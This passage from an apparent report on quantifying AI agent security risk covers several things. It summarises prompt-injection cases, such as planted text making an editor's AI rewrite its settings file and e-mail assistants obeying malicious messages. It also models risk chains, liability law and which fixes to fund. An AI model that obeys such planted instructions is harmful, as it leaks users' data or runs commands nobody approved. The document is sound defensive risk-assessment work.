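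ARMO's comparison works when a developer deliberately chooses the tool. It doesn't fit Windsurf, a code editor in which planted text led the AI to change the settings file, and the editor ran the new command without anyone's approval. That was at least partly Windsurf's failure, since an approval step would have stopped the attack. OX's proposed central restriction would probably have protected many careless applications, but each developer would still have needed to check outside input. Upsonic, another product on OX's list, already had a list of permitted commands, and the researchers got around it by passing harmful arguments to a permitted one.

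Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* now states who is responsible for separating an application from a local tool. The official kits do not protect the two from each other, so anyone who runs a tool with reduced privileges has to enforce the separation. The policy adds that the local connection "is not a sandbox". A developer who reads these assumptions knows which protection to supply, but a company two steps downstream that bought a finished product may never see them. The NSA guidance also tells organisations to add controls beyond those the protocol's documents suggest.

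Sometimes a vulnerability report has no obvious recipient. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, the month before OX first contacted Anthropic. The MCP project has a group that sends each security question to the part of the project responsible for it. But the *Security Policy* for the project's sample tools excludes them from vulnerability reporting because they are teaching examples, not finished products. A developer who copies one into a real product becomes solely responsible for its flaws. Developers who use abandoned MCP tools are in the same position, and the NSA says many popular ones are no longer maintained.

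When a supplier declines a report, the assessor learns that the supplier will not break the link, but not whether the attack works. The deployer should reproduce the attack on its own configuration if it can, and otherwise set the link's probability to 1. It should also make somebody in its own organisation responsible for the link. For the calendar attack, that person could forbid any computer from having both the calendar extension and one that runs commands. Agreeing in advance on how to answer disputed reports, as in the Larch statement, lets the deployer hear of a refusal within weeks. That is better than hearing nothing, as Cline's delayed response to Khan showed.

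### Why each firm may wait for the other

Better information does not always lead to better protection, because a firm pays the whole cost of its own security but gets only part of the benefit. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed this in *Interdependent Security* (2003). In one of their examples, an airline screens its own passengers' bags but can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. The first airline's spending on security can't remove that risk, so it has less reason to spend.

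Suppose a builder and an architect share a project folder, and each has an AI agent that reads the other's files. Either firm can pay to protect its own agent against outside attacks. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance a year of a direct break-in. Three quarters of direct break-ins spread to the other firm through the folder, so an unprotected partner adds a separate 15% chance of a break-in that the firm's own protection can't stop. A firm that suffers a break-in loses $1 million, and a second break-in in the same year adds no further loss. The table gives each firm's expected yearly cost, including the price of protection.

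| Choice | Protection costs $180,000 | Protection costs $220,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both protect | $180,000 each | $220,000 each |
| Only one protects | $330,000 for that firm, $200,000 for the other | $370,000 for that firm, $200,000 for the other |
| Neither protects | $320,000 each | $320,000 each |

When protection costs $220,000, each firm would spend $100,000 less if both bought it than if neither did. But each firm is better off without protection whatever its partner does. Going without costs a firm $200,000 instead of $220,000 if its partner is protected, and $320,000 instead of $370,000 if its partner isn't. So neither firm buys protection, even though both understand the figures.

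At $180,000 the outcome depends on trust. A firm that expects its partner to buy protection should buy it too, because $180,000 is less than $200,000. If it expects the partner not to, it should also go without, because $320,000 is less than $330,000. In general, with p for the chance of a direct break-in, q for the chance of one through an unprotected partner, L for the loss and c for the cost of protection, a firm gains from protecting itself if

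c < p × L, when the partner is protected

c < p × (1 − q) × L, when the partner is not

The limits here are $200,000 and $170,000. The factor (1 − q) appears because protection saves nothing in a year when the attacker gets in through the partner anyway.

A guarantee backed by evidence can solve the $180,000 case, because each firm can then rely on the other's protection. It can't solve the $220,000 case, where each firm would rather let the other pay, but a contract could do so by making each firm pay for break-ins that spread from it. Staying unprotected would then cost a firm at least $320,000, so both would spend the $220,000.

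A firm can also treat its partner's data as untrusted, which limits the damage and makes the firm's other security spending more worthwhile. Suppose the builder spends $20,000 on checking files from the shared folder, which cuts the chance of a break-in through the architect from 15% to 5%. The builder's limit without a protected partner rises from $170,000 to $190,000, so protection at $180,000 becomes worthwhile whatever the architect does. Once the architect sees that the builder is protected, it gains from buying protection too.

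The example assumes that both firms know the probabilities and that attackers don't respond to the firms' choices. But an attacker who gives up on a protected builder may concentrate on the architect. This would raise both the architect's own risk and the risk that a break-in there reaches the builder through the folder.

### What the law assigns

Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, and small customers rarely get to set the terms. Three recent laws assign some duties directly, though none covers the whole chain.

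Article 25 of the EU AI Act sets value-chain rules for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A company becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or turns another AI system to a high-risk use. Cobbe and colleagues objected that an earlier draft could give a customer training and testing duties it had no means of fulfilling, while the original developer escaped them. The final text partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

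Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering the information, technical access and help the provider needs. This comes close to a legal demand for guarantee statements. The requirement exempts tools and components released under free and open-source licences, unless they are general-purpose models, so a company that builds on an open-source kit may get no such agreement. Paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the accounts assistant falls outside Article 25. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so a company needs to check the amended timetable.

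Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Article 53 requires them to give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations, with exemptions for some open-source models. The required minimum contents do not include attack success rates. Developers of the most capable models also have to assess systemic risks, and can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under Measure 3.3 of the Code, they should model each systemic risk with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the phrase and that experts have not agreed on a definition. These developers also have to model harms that occur in other companies' systems, but the Act doesn't oblige the owner of an ordinary invoice assistant to send them results from downstream tests.

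EU countries have to apply the revised Product Liability Directive to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The person still has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, although courts can presume some of these when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Their liability is not reduced if a third party, such as an attacker who exploited the defect, contributed to the damage.

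Under these rules, the victim doesn't have to divide the blame along the chain. But only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A person whose AI assistant deletes the family photographs may have a claim, but the accounts company can't use the directive to recover its stolen $5,000. The companies in the chain have to settle their shares of any compensation among themselves, under their contracts and national law. Courts will also have to decide when a model that follows planted text is defective, given that no developer can completely prevent a model from doing so.

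**California's SB 53** took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which broadly means single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. The law places no such duties on deployers or tool owners, so a developer may learn of an incident only if one of them chooses to disclose it.

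SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. The law gives no method for deciding what counts as a material contribution. In the Cline attack, the model's step was necessary on the probable route, but so were the shared cache and the token that still worked. The incident was far too small for SB 53 to apply, but after a larger one of the same kind, regulators would have to decide whether being a necessary link counts as a material contribution.

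## Deciding what to fix and when to reassess

Suppose the company with the e-mail assistant can make only one improvement. It can halve how often the model obeys malicious e-mails, from 2% to 1%, or halve the chance that the assistant's permission lets it send files outside, from 0.3 to 0.15. Either one halves the 0.0003 chance that a single malicious e-mail causes a leak, but over a year with 1,000 such e-mails, their effects differ widely.

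| Change | Chance of at least one leak in the year | Average number of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 0.30 |
| The model obeys 1% instead of 2% | 5.5% | 0.15 |
| The chance of an open permission is 0.15 instead of 0.3 | 3.0% | 0.15 |

The permission and the filter are fixed links here, and the other three are repeated. The two improved figures come from

0.06 × [1 − (1 − 0.0025)^1,000] ≈ 5.5%

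0.03 × [1 − (1 − 0.005)^1,000] ≈ 3.0%

When both fixed links are open, an attacker with 1,000 tries succeeds 99% of the time. The attacker still succeeds 92% of the time against the better model, so the improvement mostly delays the leak. Closing the permission blocks the route however many times the attacker tries.

The 3.0% figure applies to a group of companies, such as a supplier's customers after the supplier removes the permission from half of those that have it. A company whose staff can manage without the permission can remove it and reduce its own risk from this route to zero.

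Improving the model is sometimes the better choice. The assistant may need to send files outside to do its job, which leaves only the filter and the repeated links to work on. The improvement may also be much larger than a halving, though matching the 3.0% would require the model's rate to fall roughly sevenfold, from 2% to about 0.27%. With only ten malicious e-mails a year, halving either link gives about 0.15%, so the company should pick the cheaper change. The same is true when every leak exposes a different customer's record, since both changes halve the average number of leaks. One model also often serves many tools, so a better model can reduce the risk on routes that a change to one permission would not affect.

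### Importance measures

Reliability engineers rank the parts of a system with importance measures, which express how much each part contributes to the top event. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, describe one that Zygmund Birnbaum proposed in 1969:

Birnbaum's measure = P(top event if the link always succeeds) − P(top event if it never succeeds)

Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, recommend another, risk reduction worth, for choosing which features to improve:

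risk reduction worth = P(top event now) ÷ P(top event if the link never succeeds)

On a single chain, every link has infinite risk reduction worth, because removing any of them brings the risk to zero. The measure becomes useful once there is a second route, such as the fake login page, which adds 0.0001 to the chance of a leak per e-mail. That chance would be 0.0151 if the model always obeyed and 0.0001 if it never did. The model's Birnbaum measure is the difference, 0.015. Its risk reduction worth is the current chance, 0.0004, divided by 0.0001, or 4.

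| Link | Birnbaum's measure, one e-mail | Risk reduction worth, one e-mail | Risk reduction worth, 1,000 e-mails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model obeys | 0.015 | 4 | 1.6 |
| The permission allows the action | 0.001 | 4 | 1.6 |
| The filter misses the document | 0.0015 | 4 | 1.6 |
| An employee falls for the login page | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Birnbaum's measure ranks the model well above the permission, but only because it compares equal changes in percentage points. One point is half of the model's 2% but a thirtieth of the permission's 30%. Haugen and Rausand note that the measure ignores the link's own probability, which they call a possible weakness. Risk reduction worth gives every link on the same route the same score, since making any one of them perfect would close the route.

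The order changes in the last column. If each e-mail has a separate 0.0001 chance of catching an employee, the login page causes a leak in 9.5% of years, compared with 6.0% for the route through the model. The total is 14.9%. The login page accounts for a quarter of the risk from one e-mail, but it is the larger risk over a year because no fixed barrier blocks it.

Vesely and colleagues also define risk achievement worth, the factor by which risk would rise if a safeguard stopped working, and recommend it for deciding what to maintain. For one e-mail, a model that always obeyed would multiply the risk by 38, and a filter that missed everything would multiply it by 4. Over the year, that model would leave the total risk at 14.9%, while that filter would raise it to 36%. A company worried about the yearly figure should therefore check its filter more carefully than its model.

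Since the ranking depends so much on the measure, it is safer to recalculate the total risk with each proposed fix in place. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards took the same view in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the US nuclear regulator. The committee accepts importance measures mainly for cases where nobody can easily calculate the effect of a decision. It warns that a group of parts can matter when no single member does, that gaps in the assessment distort the measures, and that the cut-off for "important" is somewhat arbitrary. The warning about groups applies to a company with 50 assistants on one model, because one bad model update affects all of them even though each may contribute little to the risk.

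### Spending a budget on several fixes

Choosing fixes one at a time can also waste money. Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, compared ways to buy security controls for seven attack graphs, including ransomware and a software supply-chain attack, under several budgets. Buying the most effective controls first, or those that applied to the most attack steps, worked worse and less consistently than using a program to search for the set of controls that made the attacker's best remaining path least promising. The program was bound to do better because it minimised the quantity used for scoring, and its advantage depends on assumed effectiveness figures. But the simple methods do have a real weakness, because a strong control on one path achieves little if the attacker can take another. This is also why Nagaraja and Bahsi found that protecting one of five entry points barely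 helped.

Srivastava and Sah use the loss formula to derive a rule for splitting a budget between the model and the later checks. Money should keep moving to whichever side reduces expected loss more per dollar, until the two reductions are equal. In the invoice example, the assistant obeys 20% of 400 malicious invoices, 10% of the bad requests get through the checks, and each theft costs $5,000. Cutting the assistant's rate by one percentage point saves $2,000 a year, and cutting the checks' rate by one point saves $4,000. If a point costs the same on either side, the next dollar should go to the checks.

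Srivastava and Sah conclude that highly automated systems, where most failures lead to harm, should spend more on oversight. Their formula doesn't support this by itself. It multiplies the chance of a failure by the chance that a failure leads to harm, so lowering one by a percentage point reduces risk in proportion to the other. A high chance of harm after a failure therefore makes a more reliable model more valuable. Spending more on oversight makes sense only if a dollar spent there lowers the chance of harm after a failure by more than a dollar spent on the model lowers the chance of failure. That may well be true when a system has hardly any checks.

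### Choosing when the range is wide

An assessor often can't tell whether a risk is 1% or 10% but can still tell which fix is better. The table repeats the comparison for the e-mail assistant across the range of model failure rates given earlier.

| The model obeys | No change | Halve the model's rate | Halve the chance of an open permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.3% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| 2% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% |
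| 8% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

Fixing the permission ranks first in every row, so the company can choose it without settling the argument about the model. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that separate risk models may give very different estimates of annual damage but rank the fixes in the same order. They add that most current estimates may be lower bounds, because those estimates cover only some possible scenarios. A lower bound can be good enough for comparing fixes but can't show that a risk is below a limit.

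If no option is best across the whole range, the company can limit the damage an attack can do. The accounts assistant, for example, could pay out $400,000 before anyone noticed. If the bank limited payments to new accounts to $25,000 a day, the company could lose no more than that per day through this route, even if the model followed every malicious instruction and the clerk approved every payment. The limit would also reduce losses from unforeseen attacks that use the same route.

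The remaining option is to pay for a measurement, which is worth its cost only if some result would change the decision. Suppose the e-mail assistant can reach one document worth $1 million, and a new filter that would stop every leak on this route costs $20,000 a year. The expected loss without the filter is between $43,000 and $60,000, depending on the model's failure rate. The filter is worth buying at either end of that range, so testing the model could not change the decision, even though its failure rate was the largest source of uncertainty in the earlier simulation. Looking up the permission could change the decision, because there is a 70% chance that the permission is closed and the company doesn't need the filter. This check takes minutes and saves $14,000 on average.

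Haugen and Rausand suggest starting with rough figures, calculating Birnbaum's measure, and then collecting good data only for the events that score highest. This is a quick way to find candidates, but better data on a high-scoring event won't necessarily change a decision. More data also may not settle a disagreement about what the data mean. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two groups of experts gave different probabilities for the same scenario because they interpreted the AI's capabilities differently. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, experts' ransomware estimates differed much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. For such quantities, counting attacks may be more useful than running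 another benchmark.

A finding is also useless if nobody can act on it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployed system whose evaluators delivered findings every two weeks for five months, during which the system changed only three times. This suggests a shortage of repair work rather than information, though bundling repairs into a few releases would produce the same pattern. A team in this position should probably move money from testing to repair.

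### Average losses and intolerable ones

A company may be better off accepting a higher expected loss to avoid a single loss it couldn't survive. Suppose one set of controls leaves a company with ten thefts a year of $5,000 each, an expected loss of $50,000. Another set stops those thefts but leaves a 1% chance each year of losing $4 million, an expected loss of $40,000. If the company can't survive a loss above $2 million, the second set gives it a 1% chance of bankruptcy each year, or nearly 10% over ten years.

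The company should therefore first decide which outcomes it could not tolerate and the highest probability it would accept for each. It can then compare expected losses among the options that meet those limits. Srivastava gives a reason to keep the two questions separate even when a control clearly works. Monitoring may reduce the average loss by catching most ordinary failures, yet make no difference when a shared fault produces more alerts than staff can handle. Srivastava would calculate the average of the worst losses only if there is a defensible distribution, and would otherwise use the stress scenario without assigning it a probability.

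### How evidence goes out of date

Test results lose their value when the system changes and when attackers improve. Rerunning every test after every change would be safest, but few teams could afford it. In R-BED, Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence carry a record of the exact configuration tested, the date, the owner, a review date, an optional expiry date and the components it depends on. When a component changes, the record determines what happens to the evidence. These are the default responses:

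| Size of the change | Critical dependence | Relevant dependence | Peripheral dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | Nothing | Nothing |
| Minor | Retest | Review | Nothing |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing approval until a stated deadline, but it can't support a new decision. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported counts as unresolved, and whoever approved the system must reconsider the approval if it depended on that evidence. An approval can't outlast the expiry date of any evidence it relies on. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest.

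For the e-mail assistant, the 2% failure rate depends on the model, so a major model update would invalidate it. The check of the permission depends on the settings, so it would still be valid. The company would rerun one test instead of five.

The scheme depends on accurate lists of dependencies. In Srivastava's invented refund agent example, the model is listed as a critical dependency of the test of the server's limit, so a major model update invalidates the test. But testers forced the over-limit requests themselves, and the server rejects them whatever the model does, so a review would probably be enough. Leaving out a dependency is more dangerous than overstating one. If Cline's release job had had a record, GitHub's new cache schedule would have triggered a reassessment only if somebody had listed that schedule as a dependency and recognized the notice as a change to it. The scheme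 also has no rule for many small patches that add up to a large change.

Approvals still need an expiry date, because attackers can improve while the system stays the same. Srivastava suggests a maximum of 90 days for the most serious risks. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after about ten weeks, so a company that adopts each new release will often change models before the approval expires.

R-BED is a specification by Srivastava, an independent researcher, who says that nobody has validated any of it empirically and calls its default responses and time limits illustrative. It is unclear whether teams can keep such records without too much time or expense. Naming each result's configuration and dependencies seems worthwhile regardless, since readers can't otherwise tell whether the result still applies.

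### Checking an assessment against events

A year without a leak is only weak evidence that the assessment was right. With two links fixed, the e-mail assistant has an estimated 94% chance of going a year without a leak, but a company whose true risk was half or double the estimate would usually have no leak that year either.

The company can check its estimates sooner by counting near misses. The assessment predicts that, of 1,000 malicious e-mails, 500 reach the model and it obeys ten. If the logs show that it obeyed 40, the estimated 2% rate of obedience is wrong, even if the permission blocked every one. The company should record which link, if any, stopped each attempt. Srivastava adds that every failure or near miss should lead to at least one change in the evaluation, such as a new test or the withdrawal of old evidence. The counts will be too low if staff don't recognise some attacks,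 so the company can send a few test attacks and check how many are logged.

A team can test its attack tree against incidents at similar systems. It first dates the tree and stops editing it, because almost any incident looks predictable afterwards, and then compares the tree with each new incident. If the attacker's route isn't on the tree, the team finds out whether it missed a component, an attacker's method or a mistake by staff.

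A second team can build the chain from the same documents without seeing the first team's work. The chemical industry has a precedent for this. Risø reports that seven teams analysed the risk of the same ammonia store in a European project from 1998 to 2001. Because all seven teams studied the same plant, differences in their results came from the analysts.

Two teams can estimate how many routes both have missed with a method ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 12 routes, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are probably missing. The method assumes every route is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious ones, so the true number missing is likely to be higher.

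These checks work best for attacks that happen often. In a September 2026 report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues say that how to validate models of catastrophic AI risk remains unresolved. The usual test is to compare a risk model's predictions with outcomes, but the catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for outcomes would defeat the purpose of the risk models. The experts did not agree on what standard of validation would be both achievable and good enough to justify using them.

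Analysts can partly check a risk model by varying each input and seeing whether the result or the order of the most important inputs changes. A stable result is less vulnerable to bad inputs, but it can still be wrong if the model leaves out an attack route, because varying the inputs won't reveal the omission. Researchers can also test one part of the model in a controlled trial, for example by measuring how much AI helps novice hackers, but this doesn't test the whole attack chain.

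The workshop reached no consensus on how often to update a risk model, though participants generally agreed that a fixed schedule is not enough on its own. They would also reassess when a much more capable AI model is released, a new kind of attack appears, or a core assumption fails. To notice a failed assumption, somebody has to keep a list of the assumptions and the evidence for each. The experts considered this an easier problem than validation.

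### Reviewing someone else's assessment

A reviewer should judge the calculation before reading the conclusion. Malacaria and Zhang asked four AI models to rate defence plans and found that labelling a poor plan "optimal" greatly improved its rating. On the larger attack graphs, the models also underrated some of the best plans. Human reviewers may be less suggestible, but hiding the labels is an easy precaution.

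| What to check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Assume the model never fails, and look for another route to the harm | The assessor started from the model and missed other routes |
| For each probability, find out which earlier links had succeeded in the test | The assessor multiplied separate measurements as if they were independent |
| Mark each link as fixed or repeated | The yearly figure treats a setting as a new gamble on every attempt |
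| Replace each "no failures" with its upper bound | A small test passes for proof of safety |
| Ask what the testers tried after they had seen the defences | The figures cover only attackers who don't adapt |
| Compare the tested configuration and date with the system now running | The evidence is out of date |
| Recalculate the total risk with the proposed fix in place | The fix improves a link but hardly changes the risk |
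| Look for the worst plausible loss, stated separately from the average | A low expected loss hides an intolerable outcome |
| Ask which result would have changed the decision | The assessment justifies a choice somebody had already made |
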